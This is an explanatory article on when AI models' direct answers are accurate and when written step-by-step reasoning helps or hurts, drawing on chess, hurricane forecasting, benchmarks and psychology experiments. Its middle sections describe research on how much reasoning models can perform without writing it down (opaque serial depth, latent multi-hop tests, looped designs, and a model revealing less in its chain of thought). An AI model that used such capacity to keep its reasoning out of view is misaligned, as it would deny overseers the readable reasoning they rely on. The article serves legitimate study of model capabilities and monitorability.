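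The network got better feedback than a human player, who finds out only what followed from the move they played. The network received a grade for every alternative too. It also had far more practice, training on about 41 billion graded moves, counting repeats. A person who studied one per second without sleeping would need about 1,300 years to get through them.

The network reached an Elo rating of 2895 in fast "blitz" games against people on Lichess. Elo ratings measure playing strength from results, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76%. The network also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Memorization can't explain this, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data.

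The network's playing strength is less clear. Ruoss and colleagues describe its play against people as grandmaster level, but its rating against other programs was 2299, while Stockfish at the setting used for training reached 2713. They suggest several possible reasons for the gap. People tend to resign lost games, while programs play on; programs may punish occasional tactical mistakes more severely; and the two groups' ratings may not be comparable. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) prefer the label "master" and point out that nobody has tested these networks in games with classical time limits.

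Later networks did better with much less computation. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, redesigned the network around the geometry of the board and trained it on games that the chess program Leela had played against itself. In a tournament between programs, the results were as follows:

| Player | Elo rating | Puzzles solved | Calculations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' network, rating each legal move | 2299 | 94.2% | 427 billion |
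| Chessformer, one evaluation | 2374 | 93.5% | 7.6 billion |
| Chessformer, rating each legal move | 2466 | 97.2% | 152 billion |

The middle row is the purest example of a direct answer, since the move comes from one forward pass. Written reasoning had not produced similar play by April 2026, when *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* reported that its authors knew of no language model that played competition-level chess by reasoning in words.

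Chess also shows how much a model's skill depends on what the feedback measures. Miłosz and colleagues trained one copy of a Chessformer network only on puzzles, which have one clearly winning move, unlike most positions in a game. That copy improved more at puzzles than any other version they tested, but its playing strength fell by roughly 260 Elo points.

### Hurricane forecasts

The weather is less predictable than chess, but it obeys stable physical laws, and forecasters find out within days whether they were right. Traditional physics-based models use supercomputers to solve equations for the movement of air and heat. AI weather models instead learn from past weather what tends to come next. They don't write out any reasoning, but they do work in steps, using each predicted state of the atmosphere to predict a later one.

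Google DeepMind trained its hurricane model on nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and the records of nearly 5,000 storms, according to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026). Its three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. The underlying method comes from Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, who trained their network directly on a proper scoring rule for quantities such as wind speed, the continuous ranked probability score. For every possible speed x, the rule takes the forecast probability that the wind will be no stronger than x and computes its Brier score. It then adds up the scores over all values of x:

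CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[y ≤ x])² dx

Here F(x) is the forecast probability, y is the wind speed that occurred, and 1[y ≤ x] equals 1 if y was at most x and 0 otherwise.

The US National Hurricane Center began using AI models in June 2025. Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist at the Miami television station WPLG Local 10, compared DeepMind's model with the center's official forecasts in *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). In 2025, the model predicted storms' paths more accurately than the center did at most time ranges. It was more accurate again in 2026, through September 6, by as much as 30% for five-day forecasts. The model and the center were about equally accurate on storm strength.

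In October 2026, conventional models at first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head for southeastern Louisiana. DeepMind's model pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start, and the storm came ashore there, according to *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026). One storm is weak evidence, but an independent test is consistent with the seasonal figures. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared a DeepMind model with the leading European physics-based system on 41 storms from 2025. For about 90% of the storms, the AI model gave a higher probability to the places where the storm went.

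The comparison with human forecasters is less one-sided than it looks from the 30% figure. Lowry says the center deliberately gives up some accuracy for consistency, because it is hard to plan an evacuation around a forecast that shifts widely every six hours. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smallest average error, but its forecasts jumped around. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, thought the official forecast had settled on the right path sooner.

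In eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), the center's Dan Brown says specialists still decide which models best fit a given storm. They also examine live aircraft and satellite data, which he says an algorithm does not use to judge a storm's current structure. As in the payroll contract example, a forecaster may have cues that are missing from the model's input.

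A favorable environment doesn't guarantee a good model. Lowry reports that the European weather center's AI model predicted storms' paths well in 2025 but was worse at predicting their strength than a simple average of past storms. Its developers introduced a correction in August 2026 that cut the error to a third in tests on the 2025 season. Two AI models can forecast the same storms and learn very different things about them, so people can use the conditions to judge where skill is possible but need to test a particular model to find out whether it has that skill.

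### A language model that learns from outcomes

Chess and weather models each do one job. Ding and colleagues tried to give similar feedback to a general decision model, Bongard, which takes the same kinds of questions as Jev and writes no text. They cite Kahneman and Klein's work on feedback and try to supply that feedback in the last of three training stages.

This stage used 29 simulated environments, including games, business simulators and computer tasks. In a given situation, the software tried every legal action and recorded how often each outcome followed, or calculated the exact probabilities where it could. The researchers then trained Bongard on these probabilities with a proper scoring rule. As in Ruoss and colleagues' work, the feedback covered actions that a person in that situation would never have tried.

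Ding and colleagues tracked Bongard's progress on a fixed panel of 16,992 questions. Its share of correct answers rose from 50.6% to 64.8% during this stage, and its Brier score improved from 0.482 to 0.289. This is good evidence that feedback from outcomes can improve direct answers, but the panel came from the same environments as the training. The researchers acknowledge that they have not directly tested how well Bongard judges consequences in unfamiliar environments.

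Bongard also improved on questions from outside the simulations. On one set of 199, its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 73.9%. It is hard to say how much of this gain came from learning from outcomes, because the stage began with 8.5 hours of mostly supervised training, in which the model learns from ready-made answers, followed by only 2.5 hours of simulations.

Customers of commercial decision models usually know less than this. TypeSafe says it trains Jev for calibrated probabilities but has not published the full method, so customers can't tell whether Jev got good feedback on tasks like theirs.

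### Long-range political forecasting

At the other extreme, long-range political forecasting has weak cues and feedback that arrives years later. Tetlock's experts did badly at it, and a model faces the same obstacles. Training on old forecasts could teach a model some base rates, such as how often governments of a certain kind last ten years. But there are few comparable cases, and the conditions that produced them may have changed.

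There is no good direct evidence yet on how well current models make ten-year forecasts, because none of those forecasts has come due. The training text may contain the answers to old questions, so those are not a reliable test. A model asked to "predict" from the standpoint of 2010 has probably learned from articles written in 2020. Researchers can use new questions that resolve within months, but success on those would not establish skill over ten years, just as a psychotherapist's good short-term judgments don't establish skill at long-term ones.

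People can forecast political events with some skill. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, cite Tetlock's later work, in which "superforecasters" who used structured methods and regularly checked their calibration beat both ordinary experts and purely statistical approaches. A model with similar feedback might also improve, but only as far as the available cues allow.

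In an irregular environment, a good model should at least return probabilities that reflect the lack of cues. Ding and colleagues tested this by asking eight chat models for fair random choices, such as a coin flip, 40 times each. Four answered "heads" every time. On a ten-sided die, seven of the eight chose 7 in at least 95% of trials. Jev gave heads a probability of 0.80, and Bongard gave it 0.500.

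The chat models' unanimous answers would badly mislead anyone who read them as confidence. Bongard's result is better, but its training included questions with known random mechanisms, and a coin flip is easy to recognize as random. A question about an election in 2036 may be harder to recognize as unpredictable because it may look much like one that a well-informed person could answer.

Other domains have no recorded outcomes. No later event can show that an AI answer about the news was neutral, for example, so Goldfarb and colleagues used expert ratings as the standard for their automated judge of neutrality. The experts agreed fairly well (0.72 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and the judge matched their consensus with a score of 0.86 out of 1. This shows that a model can reproduce expert judgment, but not that the judgment is good.

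Goldfarb and colleagues suggest that important tasks in intelligence analysis and legal reasoning may meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions. Shanteau's review gives some reason for doubt, because it listed intelligence analysts and court judges among the groups that performed poorly. If he was right, a model could match the consensus of these experts perfectly and still be unreliable.

### Shortcuts

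A model may learn a cue that works in the training data for the wrong reason, which researchers call shortcut learning. Suppose most of the urgent tickets in the payroll company's records came from one large client, whose emails end with a legal notice. A model could learn to treat the notice as a sign of urgency. It would score well on held-back tickets from the same records, but it would also give that client's password questions a 5.

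People take shortcuts too, as the baseball scouts did when they judged players by their looks. But a person usually understands what the task is for and might wonder why a legal notice should matter, whereas training rewards a model for using any cue that lowers its error.

Ding and colleagues warn that supervised training leaves a model prone to relying on a question's template or on patterns in how the options appear. After this first stage, Bongard correctly answered 75.7% of reworded questions, but only 44.8% of questions the researchers had turned into their logical opposites. More training, partly aimed at making the model treat equivalent questions alike, raised these figures to 85.9% and 71.1%.

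The first condition carries over less well because models can learn shortcuts. Even if the environment contains valid cues and the model has practiced on millions of cases, it may not have learned those cues. A high test score can't rule this out if the test examples contain the same shortcut. Rewording the question or removing a suspicious feature, such as the legal notice, is a better check.

### Inherited errors

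Fast, clear and plentiful feedback can also be wrong. When Stockfish finds a forced win, it reports the number of moves to checkmate instead of its usual score, and Ruoss and colleagues recorded all such positions as a 100% chance of winning. A win in three moves therefore got the same score as a win in five. In completely winning positions, their network sometimes switched between plans and risked a draw or even a loss, so the researchers had to let Stockfish choose among the top moves there.

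Weather models seem to have inherited a more serious error. Developers train many of them on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that underestimates the strongest winds in tropical storms. Chalumeau and colleagues found that two leading AI models also underestimated peak winds, even though their developers had trained them further on data with less of this bias. This suggests that ERA5 still affects them, although the study did not isolate the effect of the further training. The physics-based system predicted storm strength more accurately, although it was worse at predicting where storms would go.

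Not every error in the labels ends up in the model, because random errors tend to cancel out, as they did when Goldberg averaged the ratings of 29 psychologists. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) describes earlier work in which a network trained on many people's chess games played better than any of those people. Errors that the labelers share do not cancel out, and training on more data of the same kind only reinforces them.

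Training a model on human ratings weakens the second condition, because Kahneman and Klein mostly had in mind feedback from real outcomes. A nurse eventually finds out whether the baby was ill, but a model trained on nurses' ratings learns what the nurses thought. Tests against the same ratings will count the nurses' shared mistakes as correct answers.

### More practice, but on different cases

In people, long practice in a regular environment is a fairly good sign of skill. Models get far more practice than any person, but it may cover the wrong cases. Mészáros and colleagues showed this with a network the same size as Ruoss and colleagues' largest. They trained it on Stockfish's best moves in ordinary chess, then entered it in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish or a related program.

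The network came third of six in ordinary chess, fifth in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions, and last in Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king. All three games are perfectly regular, and they differ only in how closely they resemble the training data. The network's moves were still legal 99.4% of the time in Chess960 and 96.0% in Horde, so its play still looked competent after its strategy had stopped working.

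Against people on Lichess, however, the network's rating was about the same in Chess960 (1571) as in ordinary chess (1550). Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human players also rely on familiar patterns, so they play worse when the pieces start on different squares. How much an unfamiliar case matters may therefore depend on whether the alternative to the model is a person or a program that searches.

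For weather models, the unfamiliar cases are often the most dangerous ones. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that the AI model Pangu-Weather predicted the paths of tropical storms better than physics-based models overall, but did worse on the few that turned suddenly. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in AI forecasts of record-breaking weather. Physical equations still apply in conditions nobody has recorded before, while patterns learned from past weather may not.

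These results don't mean that AI models fail at extreme weather in general. Chalumeau and colleagues note that earlier studies mostly tested models that give a single forecast. When they tested newer models that produce many possible forecasts, those models' advantage over the physics-based system was larger near tropical storms than across the whole globe.

*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2024) describes the most direct experiment. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained one version of an AI model on their full set of weather data from 1979 to 2015. For the other versions, they removed Category 3 to 5 storms, the strongest on the usual scale, either worldwide or from a single ocean basin. They then tested every version on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

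The version trained without strong storms from any region could not forecast them accurately. Training on strong storms in one region helped the model forecast those in another, so the examples did not have to be local. All the versions were about equally accurate on global weather overall, so a developer who looked only at the overall score would not have known which one would fail in a Category 5 hurricane.

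## Where does step-by-step reasoning make answers more accurate?

Mathematics is one of the areas where written steps improve accuracy most, even though arithmetic meets both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for reliable intuition almost perfectly. The rules of arithmetic never change, and developers can generate as many correct training examples as they like. Written steps probably help because a network can do only a limited amount of computation in a single forward pass.

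### What fits into one forward pass

Nearly all language models are transformers, networks in which each layer can combine information from all the tokens so far. A layer does a huge number of calculations at once, but a calculation that depends on the result of another usually has to happen in a later layer, and the number of layers is fixed.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures this limit. It defines a model's opaque serial depth as the longest chain of simple operations the model can perform between one piece of readable text and the next. Each operation combines at most two numbers. Adding four numbers has a depth of two, because the model can add two pairs at the same time and then add the two results. Adding 1,024 numbers the same way has a depth of ten.

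By one calculation, the depth of the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family is at most 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T operations, where T is the number of tokens in the text. At the model's maximum text length, this limit is 11,662. Doubling the length of the text raises the limit by only 20 operations, even though the longer text may describe a problem with twice as many steps.

A depth of 11,662 also allows far fewer than 11,662 useful steps, because each operation may be as small as one addition or multiplication, and a useful step, such as recalling a fact, takes many operations. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* (2026) uses a similar measure and finds that depth closely follows the number of layers, has grown slowly in recent years, and is below 17,000 in every open model that reasons in ordinary text.

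Written steps get around the limit. During a forward pass, information in a standard transformer moves only from lower layers to higher ones, so the lower layers can't use a result computed near the top. Once the model writes that result as a token, the lower layers can use it in the next pass. Each further pass lengthens the chain of operations.

### Following a ball under five cups

Suppose there are five cups in a row, with a ball under cup 2. Someone swaps the cups in positions 2 and 4, then 1 and 3, 4 and 5, 2 and 5, 1 and 2, 3 and 5, and finally 1 and 4. Where is the ball?

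A model that writes out its steps can record the ball's position after each swap: 4, 4, 5, 2, 1, 1, 4. It needs only the previous position and the next swap to work out each new position, so each step is no harder in a list of 700 swaps than in a list of seven.

A model that answers directly has to process the whole list of swaps within its layers. If it handled one swap per layer, a 60-layer network would fail on lists longer than 60 swaps. A better method is to combine neighboring swaps into pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on until one overall rearrangement is left. This takes six rounds for 64 swaps and ten for 1,024. But the number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, and training has to produce a network that uses this method.

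Some long problems are easier than the cups. If someone flips a light switch 1,000 times, we only need to know whether the number of flips is odd or even. The order doesn't matter, so a network can count all the flips at once. The cups are harder because the effect of each swap depends on where the earlier ones left the ball.

### What the theory proves

When a transformer with a fixed number of layers answers directly, the only problems it can solve for inputs of any length are those in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that a circuit of manageable size can solve in a fixed number of rounds, however long the input.

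Written steps greatly expand this class of problems. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proved that a transformer with T written steps can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can solve, if the network can be slightly wider for longer inputs. Roughly, the transformer writes down the output of one gate at a time. If the number of steps can grow as a power of the input's length, this covers everything that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. With no limit on the steps, a transformer can carry out any computer program, according to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

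But a few written steps may not be enough. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that the transformer still can't solve problems outside TC⁰ if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. For a long list of swaps, it has to write closer to one step per swap.

Keeping track of five cups is the same problem as combining rearrangements of five items, one of Li and colleagues' main examples. They show that a transformer whose calculations have a fixed number of digits can't solve it directly for lists of rearrangements of every length. If the number of digits may grow slightly with the list, the result depends on a conjecture that was widely believed but unproven when they wrote. *Let Me Think!* (2025) gives another example, deciding whether a path connects two points in a network, which also depends on an unproven assumption.

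These results are limited evidence about real models. They concern lists of unlimited length, but a 60-layer network using the pairing method could in principle handle any list that fits in its prompt. They also show what some network could compute, which may differ from what models learn to compute in training.

Li and colleagues trained small transformers on four tasks. Shallow networks could learn one of them, modular addition, without writing out steps. The other three, which include working out the result of a series of rearrangements, seem to require many steps in sequence. Networks that answered these directly either needed many layers or failed, but a few layers were enough when the networks wrote out the steps.

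### The evidence from 2024

The theory suggests that written steps should help most when each step depends on the last. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, set out to find where they help in practice. They screened 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared a chain of thought with direct answers, in a total of 1,218 experiments. The average gains were as follows:

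| Type of task | Gain from written steps, in points |
|---|---|
| Symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or finding the shortest path | 14.2 |
| Mathematics | 12.3 |
| Logical reasoning | 6.9 |
| Everything else | 0.7 |

The researchers then tested 14 models on 20 sets of questions and found much the same pattern. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by as much as 66.9 percentage points on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. It helped little or not at all on questions about common sense, language understanding and reading comprehension. One of the common-sense questions asks where on a river you can hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day. The answer is a waterfall, which takes little reasoning to work out.

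The clearest result came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. As much as 95% of the total accuracy gain from step-by-step reasoning came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. On the rest, direct answers were almost as accurate as reasoned ones. However, a developer can't rely on the equals sign to decide when to ask for reasoning, because it may appear only after the model has started working.

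Sprague and colleagues also tested how much of the gain comes from planning a solution and how much from carrying it out. They had models write a plan for solving each problem, which for the mathematics questions was a short Python program. The models then either gave the answer straight from the plan or worked through it step by step. On many of the tests, most of the gain came from working through the steps, which fits the idea that the models had trouble keeping track of intermediate results. In most cases, running the plan with ordinary software was even more accurate.

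Some results don't fit this pattern as well. Written steps helped 10 of the 14 models on StrategyQA, whose questions are about general knowledge but break down into several parts. They didn't improve accuracy overall on MuSiQue, whose questions also require combining several facts. Perhaps MuSiQue's questions took few enough steps for a model to answer them in one forward pass, but the experiment didn't test that.

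### More accurate on average, but less consistent

In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (2025), Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School tested models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They asked each question 25 times with an instruction to answer directly and 25 times with one to think step by step.

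Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised average accuracy by 4.4% to 13.5% in five models that had not been trained to reason, although the smallest gain was not statistically significant. Responses took 35% to 600% longer. On a stricter measure, which counted only questions that a model got right all 25 times, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved by 10.1% but Gemini 1.5 Pro fell by 17.2%.

Step-by-step reasoning can raise a model's average accuracy while making it less reliable on easy questions. Suppose a model always gets an easy question right when it answers directly, but only 97% of the time when it reasons. Its chance of answering correctly 25 times in a row falls from 100% to about 47% (0.97²⁵ ≈ 0.47). If reasoning also raises its accuracy on a hard question from 20% to 60%, its average accuracy across the two questions goes up, but it still has almost no chance of getting the hard one right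 25 times in a row. A company that needs the same ticket to get the same rating every time might reasonably prefer the direct answer.

The Wharton team also tested three reasoning models, and telling them to think step by step made little difference. Two improved by about 3% and one got worse by about the same amount. This is weak evidence about the value of reasoning itself, because such models normally reason whether or not the prompt asks for it.

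### Is it still only mathematics and logic?

Sprague and colleagues tested models that reasoned step by step only when prompted. Developers have since trained models to reason, and reasoning now helps on a wider range of tasks. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) compared reasoning models with similar models that lacked this training. The reasoning models did essentially no better on about 10% of the benchmarks, but scored more than five points higher on most of the others.

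The gains were still much larger in mathematics and programming. Reasoning models barely improved at writing fiction or at guessing where someone took a photograph. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also warns that benchmarks tend to consist of questions with clear answers, which reasoning models are best at. The share of everyday tasks that benefit may therefore be smaller than 90%.

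Comparing two different models also mixes the effect of step-by-step reasoning with the effect of training, which may improve direct answers too. Epoch AI tried to separate these effects using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended thinking. It roughly estimated that the training and the extra thinking contributed about equally to the improvement over the previous Claude model.

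Comparing one model with its thinking on and off, or two closely matched versions of it, is therefore more informative. The largest differences appear on tasks like the cups. *Reasoning Primitives in Hybrid and Non-Hybrid LLMs* (2026) tested matched versions of open models on recalling information and keeping track of changes. The versions trained to think did consistently better, often by a large margin.

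Written steps can also help with social questions that have many parts. HiToM tests models on nested beliefs, such as where Anna thinks Ben thinks the keys are. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that prompting models to reason step by step considerably improved the scores of those that otherwise answered directly. A model has to keep track of who saw what, and each level of belief builds on the one below, even though the questions involve no equations or formal logic. But thinking at length was not always better. Qwen3-32B solved some of the hard questions only with thinking on and others only with it off.

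Thinking often doesn't make answers more accurate on simpler tasks. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested models on questions about the letters in words, such as whether a word is a palindrome. Gemma4-31B did almost equally well with thinking on and off on four tasks, and Qwen3.6-27B sometimes did better with it off. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports that when models judge other models' answers, their judgments with and without thinking agree on most ordinary chat examples and differ more on reasoning problems.

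Step-by-step reasoning does not necessarily help on every task labeled "logic". *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) measured how often models recovered from errors. Thinking models recovered two to three times as often as ordinary ones on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. But ordinary models recovered more often on LogiQA2, a test of logical reasoning. The paper attributes this to LogiQA2 depending more on pattern matching than on extended reasoning.

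Turning thinking off does not always produce a direct answer, so some of these comparisons may understate how much written steps improve accuracy. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) tested Qwen3-8B on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult high-school mathematics competition. With thinking off, the model's answers averaged 4,062 tokens, more than twice as long as those of a similar model without a thinking mode. They contained the word "wait" 646 times, which suggests that the model was still reconsidering its work.

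The 2024 finding is therefore too narrow for current models. Written steps now help with many tasks outside mathematics and formal logic, but they still help most on tasks where a model has to carry results from one step to the next.

### How far models get without writing anything

Another way to study the limit is to forbid written reasoning and make the questions gradually harder. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, did this with chains of facts in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026). For example, he asked which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. The model has to recall that Tesla died at 86, then that element 86 is radon. In a three-step question, he asked for the state flower of the Nth US state to join the union, where N is the age at which Alexander Pushkin died. Pushkin died at 37, the 37th state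 was Nebraska, and Nebraska's flower is goldenrod.

Guessing the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time. The models had to answer immediately, with these results:

| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On four-step questions, every model did about as well as chance or only slightly better.

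Another of Greenblatt's tests measures how adding one more step affects accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro could add two recalled numbers, such as an age at death and the number of plays Shakespeare wrote, with 89.0% accuracy. When the question asked instead for the element whose atomic number was the sum, its accuracy fell to 36.0%. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy fell from 85.7% to 7.3%. These models can easily name an element when given its atomic number, but this question is harder because they have to find the sum first.

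Models were better at adding the answers to several separate questions, which they can recall independently, than at following a chain of the same number of steps. But the difference was smaller than Greenblatt had expected, so the length of the chain is not the only thing that matters.

Whether a model needs written steps also depends on where it gets the facts. When Greenblatt put tables of the relevant facts into the prompt and repeated the question, Claude Opus 4.5 answered all the two- and three-step questions correctly and more than 75% of the four-step ones. Looking up a fact in the prompt seems to take less of the network's capacity than recalling it from training. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models given two new facts in later training failed to combine them without written steps, but could sometimes combine a new fact with one they already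 knew. A model may therefore have learned every fact it needs and still be unable to combine them without written steps.

For the Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro scores in the table, Greenblatt added meaningless text after the question: the numbers from 1 to 300. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on three-step questions from 18% to 34%. The extra tokens give the network more places to calculate in parallel, but they add no layers, and their text holds no intermediate results because it is fixed in advance. Repeating the question worked about as well, so developers may be able to improve direct answers without asking for reasoning.

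The results for Gemini 3 Pro are less certain than the others because Google does not let users turn off the model's reasoning. Greenblatt used a workaround and counted any response with visible reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned without showing it.

These models are all about a year old or more, and newer ones may manage longer chains. Some developers are experimenting with designs that avoid the limit. A "looped" transformer runs its input through the same layers several times. Other designs feed the network's internal state back into it without turning it into words. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that looping can reproduce any fixed calculation that a written chain of thought performs in the same number of rounds. Such a model could do a lot of unwritten reasoning before giving a direct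 answer.

Outsiders can't easily tell how far this has gone. Redwood Research notes that OpenAI's Astra reveals much less about its reasoning in its chain of thought than the company's earlier models did. The cause is unclear, but Redwood considers the public evidence consistent with a deeper architecture.

### A third condition

Regularity and good feedback don't explain why Gemini 3 Pro can add two facts but often fails to name the element that the sum points to. Ages at death and atomic numbers never change, and the model evidently learned them. A third condition seems necessary: **the task must need no more dependent steps than the model can carry out before it answers.**

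If intuition is recognition, as Simon thought, it can supply only answers that a cue brings to mind. Kahneman and Klein had little reason to spell this out, because nobody expects an accountant to know 4,718 × 6,293 at a glance, even though multiplication is perfectly regular and teachers corrected the accountant's sums for years.

The condition about practice doesn't cover this case, because practice can make the answer to 6 × 7 recognizable but can't do so for every problem. There are ten ways to swap two of five cups, which makes 10²⁰ different lists of 20 swaps. No training set could include more than a tiny fraction of them, so a network needs a method that works on lists it has never seen.

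A better objection comes from chess. Choosing a good move seems to require a long search through possible replies, yet Ruoss and colleagues' network played well without searching. It learned patterns in training that usually lead to a good move, even in new positions. The number of steps a task needs therefore depends partly on whether such patterns exist and on how exact the answer has to be. The second-best chess move is often good enough, but missing a single swap of the cups can put the ball in the wrong place.

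The game of Nim suggests that the third condition may also be too narrow. Players take turns removing objects from one of several heaps, and in the usual version whoever takes the last object wins. A player can play perfectly by writing the size of each heap in binary and leaving an even number of 1s in every column. For example, with heaps of 3, 4 and 5, the winning move is to take two from the heap of 3. The game is completely regular, and a program can get unlimited feedback by playing against itself. Even so, *Mastering NIM and Impartial Games with Weak Neural Networks* (Riis, 2024) describes experiments in which programs modeled on AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's self-taught game player, struggled to learn it.

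Counting whether a column has an odd or even number of 1s is like the light switch problem, so a long chain of steps can't fully explain the difficulty. The game may be hard to learn because changing one object in one heap can turn a winning position into a losing one, which leaves few rough patterns for training to build on. So some tasks may be short enough to compute in one forward pass but still very hard to learn.

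Reasoning may instead help so much in mathematics because reasoning models have had better feedback there. Epoch AI suggests that models are easier to train where a program can check the answer. This is the second condition, applied to the reasoning instead of the direct answer. It probably explains part of the pattern, but Sprague and colleagues found large gains in mathematics even with models that reasoned only because they were prompted to.

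Written steps mainly help with the third of these conditions. If the input doesn't contain the necessary cues, the model has nothing to reason from. If training taught the model to rely on the wrong cues, it may rely on them in its written steps too. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how four models, including Claude Opus 4.5, judge sources of information. A source with specious numbers influenced them about as much as one with a plausible method, whether thinking was on or off.

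A developer can start by counting the steps in a task that depend on earlier ones. The payroll ticket has about three, working back from Friday's payday to tonight's deadline. All the facts are in the message, so this should be easier for a model than recalling three facts from training. Whether a direct answer is accurate enough depends on the model, and the developer can test this by running a few hundred such tickets with and without step-by-step reasoning.

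## Where does step-by-step reasoning make answers worse?

Reasoning step by step can also make a model less accurate. Psychologists found a similar effect in people decades before language models existed, and AI researchers have used those experiments to look for tasks on which models do worse when they reason.

### Jam, faces and apartments

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 college students' preferences for brands of strawberry jam with experts' ratings. Students who analyzed the reasons for their preferences agreed less with the experts than students who simply judged the jams. In a second study, of 243 students considering college courses, those who analyzed their reasons and those who evaluated every attribute of every course both made choices that matched expert opinion less well than other students' choices. According to JoVE's *Thinking Too Much Impairs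 Decision-Making*, the researchers thought analysis drew the students' attention to details that stood out but didn't matter.

It is debatable whether the students' preferences got worse, because a student may not enjoy the jam an expert likes best. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) concede that attitudes formed after reflection might be better informed, but they assume that people left alone often form satisfactory preferences, which analysis can disturb.

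Recognizing a face has a clear right answer. In a 1990 experiment by Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler, people watched a video of a simulated bank robbery. Those who then described the robber were 25% worse at picking the robber out of a lineup than those who listed US states and capitals instead. Psychologists call this effect verbal overshadowing.

Many laboratories repeated the experiment together because later studies suggested a smaller effect. Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014), in *Registered Replication Report*, found that people who described the robber right after the video were only 4% less likely to identify the robber than people who gave no description, while those who waited 20 minutes to describe the robber were 16% less likely. The effect is real, but it depends heavily on timing.

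Claims for "unconscious thought" have held up much worse. In a 2004 study, the psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis showed people 48 statements about four apartments, for four seconds each. People who then did a distracting task chose better apartments than people who deliberated, as if their minds had kept working on the problem unnoticed. Acker, in *New findings on unconscious versus conscious thought in decision making*, repeated a later version of the experiment with 98 students, combined results from 17 experiments and found little evidence of any advantage. Nieuwenstein and van Rijn (2012), in *The unconscious thought advantage*, looked for conditions that would produce the effect and reported more failures. After a larger replication and another review of the evidence, Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015), in *On making the right choice*, concluded that the claim had no reliable support.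 *A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect* (2015) found no significant benefit for doctors' decisions either.

Putting a judgment into words can make it worse, but there is no good evidence that people solve complicated problems better by not thinking about them.

### Six tasks on which thinking hurts people

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, looked for a quick way to find tasks where a chain of thought makes models less accurate. They picked six kinds of task on which psychologists had reported that deliberation hurts people's performance, made many more examples of each, and compared models' direct answers with the answers they gave after reasoning step by step.

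| Task | What the model had to do | Effect of step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial grammar | Judge whether a string of letters fits the same hidden rules as 15 examples | Accuracy fell in most models; GPT-4o went from 87.5% to 64.4% |
| Faces | Find the same person among five similar faces | Accuracy fell in all six models; GPT-4o went from 64.0% to 51.2% |
| Rules with exceptions | Learn the labels of ten vehicles by trial and error | Learning slowed in all three models; GPT-4o needed 12.5 rounds instead of 2.9 |
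| Logical inconsistency | Judge whether two statements contradict each other | Mixed; on one dataset GPT-4o rose from 53.2% to 93.9% and Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 73.2% to 68.2% |
| Tilting cups | Work out from a picture how much water would make two cups spill at the same angle | No significant change in any of five models |
| Apartments | Choose the best of four apartments from long lists of features | Mostly better; Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 81% to 95% when one apartment was clearly best |

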